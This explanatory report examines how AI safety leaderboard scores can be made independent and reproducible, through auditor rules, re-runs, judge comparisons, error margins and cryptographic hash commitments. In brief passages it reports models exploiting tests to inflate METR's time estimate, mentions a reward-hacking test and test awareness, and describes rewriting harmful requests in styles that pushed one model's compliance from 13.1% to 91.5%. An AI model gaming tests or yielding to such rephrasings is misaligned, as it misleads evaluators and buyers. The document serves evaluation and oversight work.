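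Random assignment is harder to apply to AI testing. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to choose from, but few organisations can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and fewer still have no tie to any developer. If each type of test had only two or three candidates, a developer could guess who they were and try to win favour with all of them. Random assignment has also met political resistance in finance. The US Senate voted in 2010 to let a public board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never set up the board.

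Leaderboards that test every important model avoid part of the problem, since the developer does not pick the scorer. Their publishers could also assign each model at random to one of two teams or outside laboratories, without telling the graders whose answers they are reading.

Random re-tests seem the most promising feature to borrow, and a little arithmetic shows how they work. Suppose a scorer gains G by flattering a developer, perhaps in the form of another contract, and loses L if anyone finds out. If r is the chance of a re-test and d is the chance that the re-test exposes the flattery, then flattering the developer pays only when

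G > r × d × L.

If 20% of results are re-tested, as in Gujarat, and re-tests detect every false result, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter cheating. If re-tests detect only half of the false results, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain.

The biggest difference between AI scores and chimney smoke measurements is how easily a re-test can detect a biased scorer. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but Reuel and colleagues found that two honest scorers often disagree about the same model. A re-test would therefore expose a scorer who gave a failing model a leading score, but would often miss one who added the two points a model needed for first place. Re-tests become more useful as scorers document their settings better, which is the subject of technical reproduction.

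Another difference is that Gujarat's plants faced a regulator that could penalise them for the pollution that honest audits revealed. Most safety scores are not backed by a similar authority, so a more accurate score will not make a model safer if buyers ignore bad scores.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system for audits of the leading developers. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and contracts would have standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between developers and auditors would have to wait through a cooling-off period. This would address Bak-Coleman's objection about recent jobs, but after a two-year wait, a former developer employee's knowledge of testing methods might be two years out of date. Barring people only from evaluating their former employer would waste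 less of their knowledge, though they could still be judging that employer's rivals.

The same authors recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AEF-1 has no such sanction, so an evaluator that fills in the checklist wrongly today risks only public criticism.

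Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on what the company says and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

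A behaviour leaderboard would probably not reach even AAL-1, because it usually tests released models from the outside and reveals little about the company. It is still useful because it can compare dozens of models at once on a narrower question. Publishers could help readers by labelling their tables to make clear that a ranking is not an audit. The paper also proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid, and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Leaderboards could adopt this rule unchanged, so that a score expires when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

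None of these designs improves a bad test, and an independent scorer using an invalid one will honestly report a score that means little. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who worked on both *Audit Cards* and *Evaluation Cards*, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

### What the law reaches

The most prominent US commitment to outside auditing is voluntary. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document. NPR reports that they pledged in it to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document covers how the companies check their own safety practices and places no duties on leaderboard publishers.

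Two state measures, SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California, deal with AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, the California bill would require auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Whether such rules apply to a leaderboard depends on what they count as an audit. A firm that a developer hires to check its compliance would likely count as an auditor. A publisher that pays for ordinary access to released models, runs its own tests and publishes a ranking is less likely to, because it has no client and certifies nothing.

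Some companies, such as Gray Swan, both run private tests for developers and publish a public tracker. If a law covered only the private tests, Gray Swan could truthfully advertise itself as a registered auditor even though the law did not cover its most widely read scores. Government buyers could address this without a new law. Brundage and colleagues already want them to write audit requirements into their contracts, and buyers could use the same contracts to exclude any leaderboard score whose publisher does not disclose its customers, owners and recent hires.

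## What it takes to reproduce a safety score

Knowing who a scorer's customers, owners and recent hires are helps a buyer decide how far to trust its scores, but a buyer who can check the scores needs less trust. "Reproducing" a score can mean recomputing it from the answers the scorer stored, running the same test on the same model again, or testing the same claim with new items. Each check catches different errors, so a score can pass one and fail another.

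### Recomputing, re-running and using new items

Recomputing a score is the check that takes the least work. The checker repeats the arithmetic from the stored answers and verdicts and, if the text is available, has people or another judge model grade the answers again. This can reveal mistakes in the sums, wrong verdicts and debatable counting rules. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how much a counting rule can matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave 30 unsafe answers to 1,200 public AILuminate prompts, or 2.5%. But OpenAI's service blocked 96 of the prompts and returned nothing for another 115, and the researchers counted all 211 as safe. Among the answers the judge graded, the unsafe rate was 3.0%. The rule matters more for VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight model that often never reached a final answer.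 Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe, but the rate falls to 11.7% if missing answers count as safe.

A checker can recompute a score only from the data the scorer releases. For their main experiment, Latif and colleagues released 6,400 verdicts without the text they were based on, so a checker can recalculate the totals but cannot repeat the judging. Recomputing also cannot show whether the scorer used the settings it claimed, or whether the model scored well by chance.

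Re-running a test can show that a score depended on luck or undisclosed settings, or that the model has changed. Latif and colleagues ran 200 harmful prompts twice on four versions of VibeThinker-3B, with the same recorded settings. In one run, a version trained with GRPO, a common method, gave 20 unsafe answers and ranked third, while the original model gave 14. In the other run, the GRPO version gave 11 and ranked first, while the original gave 20. When the researchers later collected eight answers to each prompt, the two models scored almost the same, at 15.2% and 15.4%.

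The text of the answers changed more than the scores. At most one answer in 100 was identical in both runs, although the researchers had set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which should in theory produce the same answer every time. They think tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic changed one word partway through an answer, and the rest then diverged. Anyone who re-runs the test should therefore expect to reproduce the score within its margin of error, but not the text.

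Testing with new items checks the claim that readers take from a score, such as "this model refuses harmful requests". It can show that a model has learned the test, or that the original prompts were a poor sample. Latif and colleagues rewrote the requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, in 20 styles. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests, and with 91.5% when they were rewritten in the style most effective at getting it to comply. The second figure is a worst case and doesn't make the first one wrong, but a buyer would be badly mistaken to infer from 13.1% that the model refuses most harmful requests however they are phrased.

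A model may do worse on new items because they are harder. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tried to rule this out for SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software bugs. They matched each benchmark bug with a similar one outside the benchmark from the same software project, then asked models which files needed changing. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the matched ones. The gap is consistent with GPT-4.1 having memorised some of the benchmark, but its 95% interval ran from −3 to +23 points, so it could also be due to chance.

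### What a re-runner has to keep the same

A fair re-run needs the same model, the same conditions and the same marking. The table lists what must match and how far an outsider can control each item when they can reach the model only through a company's service. The figures for Qwen3 and VibeThinker come from Latif and colleagues.

| What to keep the same | Why it matters | Can an outsider control it on a closed model? |
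|---|---|---|
| Model version | A company can update a model without changing its name | Only if the company offers fixed versions and keeps them available |
| Service settings | Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-1.7B's unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% | Only the settings the company exposes; not its filters |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | It can tell a model to refuse more or less | Its own prompt, but not instructions the company adds |
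| Harness | It decides what the model remembers and which tools it has | Its own software, but not how the service handles the conversation |
| Sampling (how the model picks each word) | VibeThinker-3B often failed to finish when it always took the likeliest word | Partly; the service may not allow a fixed random seed |
| Judge model and rubric | Judges disagree about the same text | Yes with an open-weight judge; a closed judge can change too |
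| Number of attempts | A 4% failure rate per attempt becomes 46% over 15 independent attempts | Yes, within usage limits |

The company's filters are especially hard to account for, because an outsider may not know whether the company tightened them between two runs. If a closed model's score improves on a re-run, the model may have become safer, the company may have added a filter, or the first score may have been low by chance.

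Poor records cause some of the trouble. Latif and colleagues did not record fixed versions of the commercial models or the time of each request, so nobody can tell exactly which systems they tested. They also did not record the exact revision of VibeThinker-3B, although anyone can download that model. Yang and colleagues did not fix a random seed, and they acknowledge that nobody can regenerate their models' answers exactly.

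A scorer can remove the randomness by reading the probability a model assigns to each possible answer instead of letting it write one. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, prefer this method where it is available because it gives the same result every time. Anyone running an open-weight model can read all the necessary probabilities, but services differ in how many they return. The method also works much better for multiple-choice questions than for safety tests, where the scorer usually has to examine what a model writes in response to a dangerous request. For written answers, Raza and colleagues want the scorer to keep the sampling settings in an "evidence package" and to report a margin of error with every score.

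### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from a capability test. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The run cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning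 in the Standard harness.

Many news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW admits of its own launch coverage. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI had already complained about the 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company got 38.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol by switching on two settings of its own service. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to all users were fair if testers reported the settings and the cost, but that a harness built for the benchmark was not. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses two named harnesses.

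The right score to use depends on the question. A buyer comparing two models wants the same harness for both. An official assessing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs to know its best performance, because an attacker will choose the harness that works best. For a chatbot's refusals, the most relevant harness is the one its users will have.

### What OpenAI thinks a report should show

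OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published that May, makes a similar distinction. It asks evaluators to say whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards against attack, because each purpose calls for a different harness. It then lists what a report on an advanced system should include, subject to security and confidentiality:

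- the claim the evaluation is meant to support;
- enough about the tasks for readers to understand what they test;
- the system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, such as the number of attempts, tokens, time and cost;
- the methods used to draw out the model's performance;
- checks for anything that could distort the result, such as cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, prior exposure to the answers, or a model's awareness that it is being tested.

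The last item can greatly change a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting the tests and METR stopped counting them.

A publisher that followed this list would make re-runs much easier, but the list omits the margin of error and the name of the judge model. Both matter a great deal when a leaderboard ranks models that are only a few points apart. OpenAI also has an interest in which harness becomes standard. It asks evaluators to test its own models with at least its coding tool, Codex, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. A rival's model may do worse in software that OpenAI designed around its own models. Running each model in two or three harnesses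 would show whether the ranking depends on the harness.

### How much a score depends on the judge

Changing the judge can change a ranking even when the models' answers stay the same. Latif and colleagues scored several models on two benchmarks, using two judges for each. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded both benchmarks. The second judge was Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier, on one benchmark and the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench on the other. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge counted as unsafe or as complying with the harmful request.

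| Model | AILuminate prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 | AILuminate prompts, Llama Guard 2 | SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | SORRY-Bench, its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 13.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the worst score of the three commercial models in the first column and the best in the second. The gaps are small enough that chance could explain some of this, but chance is less likely to explain the SORRY-Bench results. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Claude Opus 4.8 score almost the same when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge, but Opus scores 10 points worse than Qwen with SORRY-Bench's own judge. The two judges apply different rules about what counts as a failure, so neither ranking is simply wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also made by the same company as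 two of the models it graded.

In another test, Latif and colleagues gave the same set of answers to three judges. Claude Haiku rated about 23% of them unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. The judges ranked the tested models in mostly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but could still rank particular models differently. Of three versions of the open model OLMo 3, Haiku rated one the least safe, with 67% of its answers unsafe, while the GPT judge rated the same version the safest, at 31%.

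A judge can also be consistent and wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same stored answers five times, it gave the same verdict all five times on 98.67% of them. That consistency makes recomputing a score a precise check, but a judge that always made the same mistake would be just as consistent. Finding such mistakes requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

Yang and colleagues checked one of their own scorers against human reviewers. The scorer was meant to detect when a model had reproduced a known bug fix, a possible sign of memorisation. The reviewers found two such cases in a sample of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and three in GPT-4.1's. The scorer missed both DeepSeek cases and two of the three GPT-4.1 cases, and the only two DeepSeek answers it flagged were false alarms. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from its results. Five cases are too few to say how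 bad the scorer was, but without the human check the researchers might have reported that models rarely reproduce known fixes. Few leaderboard publishers state what would make them discard their own scorer.

Tests that use a conversation have one more source of variation, the model that plays the user. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) examines this with SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models where no safety benchmark exists. One model questions the model under test, and another judges the conversation. The researchers tried different sizes of all three models on eight Norwegian scenarios, then calculated how much of the variation in scores each explained after allowing for the other two. The tested model explained 0.52, the questioner 0.28 and the judge 0.25. (Shares measured this way can add up to more than 1.) Reassuringly, the tested model mattered most,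 but the questioner and the judge had enough effect that a publisher should name them.

The cheapest judge and the strongest questioner are both risky choices for a leaderboard. The cheapest judge, which was also the smallest, passed or marked as minor 44% of the failures that a GPT-5 judge rated serious; two larger judges did so about 10% of the time. The strongest questioner made even the safer models fail so often that the differences between them almost disappeared. That is useful for finding faults, but the resulting scores can't be used to distinguish good models from mediocre ones.

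### Sampling error and close ranks

Even with everything fixed, a score is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model fails 5 of 125 independent runs, a rate of 4%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the margin of error for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.04 and n = 125, it runs from 1.7% to 9.0%. The data are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of one in 50 and with one of nearly one in 11.

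Suppose a rival fails 10 of its 125 runs, or 8%. Its interval is 4.4% to 14.1%, which overlaps the first model's. Two models that both truly fail 6% of the time would differ by at least this much in more than one comparison in five, yet a leaderboard would rank the first model well ahead because it had half the failures. To have an 80% chance of telling a 4% model from an 8% model, a scorer needs about 550 independent runs of each. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 runs of each. Comparing models prompt by prompt can reduce these numbers, because the same prompts are often hard for different models, but many neighbouring models would still be too close to rank reliably.

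Repeating a scenario does not provide independent evidence about how a model behaves in other situations. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, so running each one five times would give 125 runs. If a model always fails one scenario and always passes the other 24, it will fail 5 of the 125 runs, but the scorer will have learned about only 25 situations.

Latif and colleagues give a formula for the variance of one prompt's average, which leads to this one for a whole score with n prompts and K runs of each:

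variance of the score = (variation between prompts + run-to-run variation / K) / n.

Adding prompts reduces both parts, while adding repeats reduces only the run-to-run part. The next table shows what happens to the 4% score when the five runs of each scenario resemble one another. It uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs (125) by 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

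| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Equivalent number of independent runs | 95% interval around 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 125 | 1.7% to 9.0% |
| 0.5 | about 42 | 1.0% to 15% |
| 1 (always the same result) | 25 | 0.7% to 20% |

In the bottom row, running each scenario 100 times instead of five would not narrow the interval. Related items cause the same problem as repeats. Yang and colleagues' 100 pairs of bugs came from only ten software projects. Their interval for GPT-4.1 was −3 to +23 points before they allowed for this, and −13 to +33 points after.

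Repeated runs are still useful because they show how far off a single run can be. Gautam and colleagues found that one run of SimpleAudit on a safety-trained model was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, on a 100-point scale. The average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away, and they concluded that ten runs are enough. But the nine runs came from the same ten, so the 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems. Leaving one run out of ten always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by nine is 0.9. By a rough calculation, the average of ten fresh runs would typically be about 3 points from the long-run average. That is accurate enough to support one Norwegian model's 14-point lead over a rival of the same size, but not a 2-point lead.

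### Checking a test whose questions are secret

Outsiders can easily re-run a test if the publisher releases every prompt, but then developers can train on the prompts and models with web access can look up the answers. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks. In 35 of the searches, the top ten results included a page linked to the task, and seven led directly to the answer. They also examined nine test set-ups on a public leaderboard of AI agents and found that test material had leaked into the software or prompts of four of them.

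In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks and to tell readers what the tasks test. A publisher can explain what private tasks test by describing them, but a description isn't enough to check a score. Publishers that keep tests private therefore need another way to let outsiders check their scores.

Some publishers already release about half of a test's prompts, as MLCommons does with AILuminate and Scale AI with FORTRESS. Outsiders can use the public half to check the harness and, if it is available, the judge. If the publisher splits the prompts at random and reports a separate score for each half, outsiders can also look for models that do better on the public half, which their developers could have seen. A small difference is weak evidence, because with 500 prompts in each half and a failure rate of 4%, the two scores could easily differ by 2 points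 through luck. Reproducing the public score also does not prove that the publisher handled the private half in the same way.

A publisher could instead give the private prompts to a trusted re-runner, such as a university or a government institute, which would repeat the test and publish only the result. This checks the private score directly, but readers have to trust the re-runner, which might get its money and access from the same companies as the publisher. The re-runner could also leak the prompts, and repeating the test on a closed model sends them to the developer's servers again.

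Checking a random sample of results, as the engineers in Gujarat did with a fifth of the auditors' measurements, takes less work and exposes fewer prompts than checking all of them. Suppose a publisher has stored 1,000 answers and 50 of the verdicts are wrong. A checker who re-grades 60 answers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 10 verdicts are wrong, enough to move a score by one point, the checker needs about 260 answers for the same chance. The publisher must commit to its records, for example by publishing a hash of them, before it learns which answers the checker will pick. Otherwise, it could correct the selected records before the check.

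Re-grading a sample of stored answers is a much more sensitive test than re-running the prompts. When Latif and colleagues graded stored text repeatedly, single verdicts differed from the majority only about 0.35% of the time, so a handful of disagreements in 60 would be suspicious. A checker who sends the same 60 prompts to a model with a 4% failure rate should expect two or three failures, and would learn almost nothing about whether the published figure should have been 6%. But only a re-run can test whether the stored answers are typical of the model. A sensible checker would re-grade a sample of every model's answers and save full re-runs for surprising scores and near-ties at the top of the leaderboard.

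The last option is to release everything when the publisher retires the test. Outsiders could then recompute every old score, and a publisher that expects this has a reason to be careful from the start. By then, however, buyers will have made their decisions. The companies may also have withdrawn the closed models, so the publisher has to release the stored answers as well as the prompts. For some safety tests it can never do so, because an answer that gives real help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous after the test is retired. Those tests will always depend on someone trusted to rerun them.

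## How an audit hash ties a published score to its evidence

An audit hash is a short string of characters calculated from the evidence behind a score. A publisher can release it before outsiders choose which answers to re-grade, without revealing the evidence itself. If anyone later changes the evidence, the calculation gives a different string, so a reader who kept the original string can detect the change.

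### What a hash function does

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed-length output called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Comparing the hashes of two files therefore shows whether the files differ, but not by how much.

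NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved hash function should have:

- **Preimage resistance:** given only a hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- **Second-preimage resistance:** given one record, nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same hash.
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find any two different records that share a hash.

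Second-preimage resistance is enough to stop an outsider from replacing a publisher's record with a forgery that has the same hash. Collision resistance also matters because the publisher writes the record itself. If collisions were easy to find, a publisher could prepare two records with the same hash, one with a score of 62 and the other with a score of 71, publish the hash, and later produce whichever record suited it.

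NIST rates the collision resistance of SHA-256 at 128 bits, which means finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years. NIST rates an older function, SHA-1, at less than 80 bits, so the same machine would find a collision within two weeks. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Anyone who publishes hashes on a leaderboard should state which function they used.

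### Building an audit record

Suppose a publisher runs Model A on 1,000 harmful prompts and reports that it handled 96.0% of them safely. The publisher first gathers everything that went into the figure:

| Part of the record | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Model A, fixed version of 3 November 2026 |
| Settings | Reasoning on, a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, the system prompt |
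| Prompts | The text of all 1,000, numbered |
| Outputs | The full text of every answer, with blanks and blocked requests marked |
| Judge verdicts | "Safe" or "unsafe" for each answer, with the judge model's name and instructions |
| Code version | The identifier of the harness and the scoring code |
| Score | 96.0 |

If the answers run to many megabytes, the publisher can keep them in separate files and put each file's hash in a short list, usually called a manifest. The hash of the manifest then covers all the files, provided the checker also hashes each file and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

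Next, the publisher has to put the record into one fixed format, because software can write the same facts in many ways. Evaluation tools often use JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes it as the format for logs from Inspect, the institute's test harness. These two JSON records have the same meaning:

`{"model": "A", "score": 96.0}`

`{"score":96,"model":"A"}`

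Two records of the same evidence have different hashes if their characters differ. A checker who rebuilt the record from that evidence could therefore get a mismatch and wrongly suspect tampering.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* removes these differences. It deletes the spaces between items, sorts the field names and allows only one way to write each number, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Both records above become `{"model":"A","score":96}`. It keeps lists in their original order, since the order of prompts may matter.

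Ordinary JSON software cannot store every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly, so a random seed of 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992. A checker who re-ran the test with the stored seed might get different answers. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text. The scheme also doesn't unify different encodings of an accented letter, so a program that converts "é" from one encoding to another without warning will change the hash of every prompt that contains it.

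Once the format is fixed, the publisher hashes the record and signs the hash with a private key, a number known only to the publisher. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature stops an impostor from issuing a record in the publisher's name and makes it hard for the publisher to deny that a signed record is its own.

The last step is to date the hash. A publisher can write any date into its own record, so a convincing date has to come from someone else, such as an outside log that records when it received the hash. The hash must also be stored somewhere the publisher can't edit. If it is only on the publisher's website beside the record, anyone who can replace the record can replace the hash too.

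### Committing to a score or a test before revealing it

A publisher may want to commit to a score before announcing it. For example, it might give a developer two weeks to repair a weakness and want to show afterwards that the developer didn't persuade it to raise the score. It could publish a hash of the score on the first day, but a plain hash would not keep the score secret. There are only 1,001 possible scores between 0.0 and 100.0 in steps of 0.1, so anyone could hash them all on a laptop and see which one matched.

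To prevent this, the publisher adds a salt, a long random number, before it hashes:

commitment = H(salt, score),

where H is the hash function. With a secret 128-bit salt, someone guessing the score would have to try each of the 1,001 scores with up to 2¹²⁸ salts. When the two weeks are over, the publisher releases the salt and the score, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the commitment.

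According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding, meaning nobody can open it to a different value. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, explains that the salt provides the hiding and collision resistance provides the binding.

A commitment doesn't force anyone to open it, though. A publisher that dislikes a result can keep the salt secret, and readers will learn nothing. The publisher should announce the opening date when it publishes the commitment, so that readers can count a missed date against it.

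Publishers can commit to private test items in the same way. Before the first run, the publisher gives each prompt its own salt and publishes the commitments. When it retires the test, it releases the prompts and salts so readers can confirm that it did not swap prompts after seeing the models' results. For example, an early commitment to all 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test would let readers rule out a late replacement that changed the top rankings. If a scenario turned out to be faulty, the publisher could still drop it openly and report the score with and without it.

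If the prompts are too dangerous to release, the publisher can open the commitments privately to a trusted re-runner, which can then confirm that the prompts are the ones the publisher committed to.

A publisher could also commit to its scoring rules. The reporting checklist from Reuel and colleagues mentions hashes of preregistrations, which are test plans an evaluator writes before seeing any results. For example, a publisher whose index combines refusals and helpful answers could commit to a weight of 80% before testing, then show later that it did not choose that weight to help a favourite.

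*TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, goes further. Test suppliers would submit their tests encrypted, with hash commitments, and put up money that they would lose if the tests were poor. The questions would stay hidden until the evaluation was over. *TRUST* says that nobody could alter, delete or cherry-pick the recorded scores. This is convincing for altering and deleting, but a developer could still cherry-pick by running private trials and choosing which ones to follow with an official run.

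#### Answers that stay secret

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes to protect the answers to a test on dangerous knowledge. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers, and an auditor publishes the questions with the hashes. A developer can hash its model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't read it from the hash.

Bricman uses the question as the salt. This stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes that works for every question, but they can still guess answers because the question is public. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. Bricman therefore suggests a hash function slow enough that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 1,001 plausible answers would still take only about 17 hours, and Bricman notes that a language model could help by ranking the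 likeliest answers first.

The method also requires a single short answer with one correct spelling, because changing one letter changes the hash. It could work for tests of what a model knows, but not for most refusal tests, where a judge has to read a page of prose and decide whether it would help a criminal.

#### Proof that a judge scored blind

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies commitments to judge models. It tests whether a judge scores an answer differently when shown which model wrote it. Seven judges scored answers from three models to 58 questions, once without the model's name and once with it. On some questions about geopolitics, the judge GLM 5.1 gave 7 more points to the Indian model Sarvam M when its name was shown.

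The evidence for this bias is mixed. In the results for all subjective questions, 2 of the 18 pairings of judge and model were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. But blind judging takes little effort, so a publisher doesn't need proof of bias to adopt it.

Readers normally have to trust a publisher's claim that its judge didn't know which model it was scoring. Pardasani and Singh propose a scheme in which the judge commits to its score with a secret salt, the system reveals the model's name, and the judge then reveals the score and salt so that they can be checked against the commitment. The commitments go on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, so that nobody can change the order of events afterwards. The researchers showed that the steps work on a local test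 ledger, which lacks the protection of many independent computers.

The order of events shows that the judge fixed its score before the official reveal of the model's name, but it does not prove that the judge was blind. An operator could have told the judge the name earlier, or the judge might have recognised the model's writing style.

### Checking one record out of many

A publisher with thousands of records could publish thousands of hashes, but it can cover them all with one. A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until a single hash remains, the Merkle root. With four records, the calculation is

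A = H(record 1), B = H(record 2), C = H(record 3), D = H(record 4)

AB = H(A, B), CD = H(C, D)

root = H(AB, CD).

Suppose a reader has the root and wants to check record 3. The publisher sends the reader that record and two hashes, D and AB. The reader does the rest:

1. Hash record 3 to get C.
2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD, and compare the result with the root.

If the result matches, record 3 was in the set when the publisher calculated the root. The reader never sees the other three records. This lets a publisher show readers some of the answers without releasing dangerous ones.

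Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Two hashes are enough for four records and ten for 1,024, so a proof for one record on a 1,000-record leaderboard needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The outsider who re-grades 60 answers out of 1,000 would need less than 20 kilobytes of proofs. Proofs stay small even for logs much larger than a leaderboard. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, cites a demonstration by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

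Salts are necessary here too, because the proof for record 3 includes D, the hash of record 4. If record 4 contained only a model's name and the word "safe" or "unsafe", the reader could find the verdict by hashing both versions and comparing them with D. Each record needs its own salt, because opening a record reveals its salt, and the reader could then use the same method on any other record with that salt.

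A Merkle root could help with disputes over secret tests. MLCommons will not show a company the AILuminate prompts its system failed. If MLCommons had published a root for all 12,000 prompts in a test, it could send a disputed prompt, the answer and the verdict to a neutral referee. The referee would need at most 14 hashes to confirm that the prompt belonged to the official set. Without the company seeing the prompt, the referee could then decide whether the judge models had made a mistake.

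### Public logs and outside witnesses

A root protects a record only if every reader has the same root. In what security engineers call a split view, a dishonest publisher could show a developer a root for records in which the developer's model scored 71, and show buyers a root for records in which it scored 62. Each would check the evidence against the root they had received and find that it matched.

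The internet already has a system for a similar problem. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, but a company that issues certificates might issue a false one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs of certificates that anyone can inspect in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The logs cannot prevent a false certificate, but the owner of the real website can find it and complain.

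These logs are append-only, which means the operator can add records but cannot remove or change old ones without detection. A Merkle tree makes this easy to check. Suppose a log had four records last week, with the root above, and now has seven. The operator sends readers one new hash covering records 5 to 7. If hashing last week's root together with this new hash gives this week's root, the first four records are unchanged. For other numbers of records, the proof may need a few more hashes, but it stays short.

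A reader who saved last week's root can therefore detect a rewritten history, but may not notice if the log gave another reader a different history from the start. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log could do this, and say their design has to treat the log as a trusted third party.

Outside witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log, and signs a new one only after checking that the log has only been added to since. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but detecting split views takes several. Readers can refuse any root that lacks enough witness signatures. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, recommends checking them before trusting a proof that a record is in the log. Each signature is also dated, so the record has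 a date that doesn't come from the publisher.

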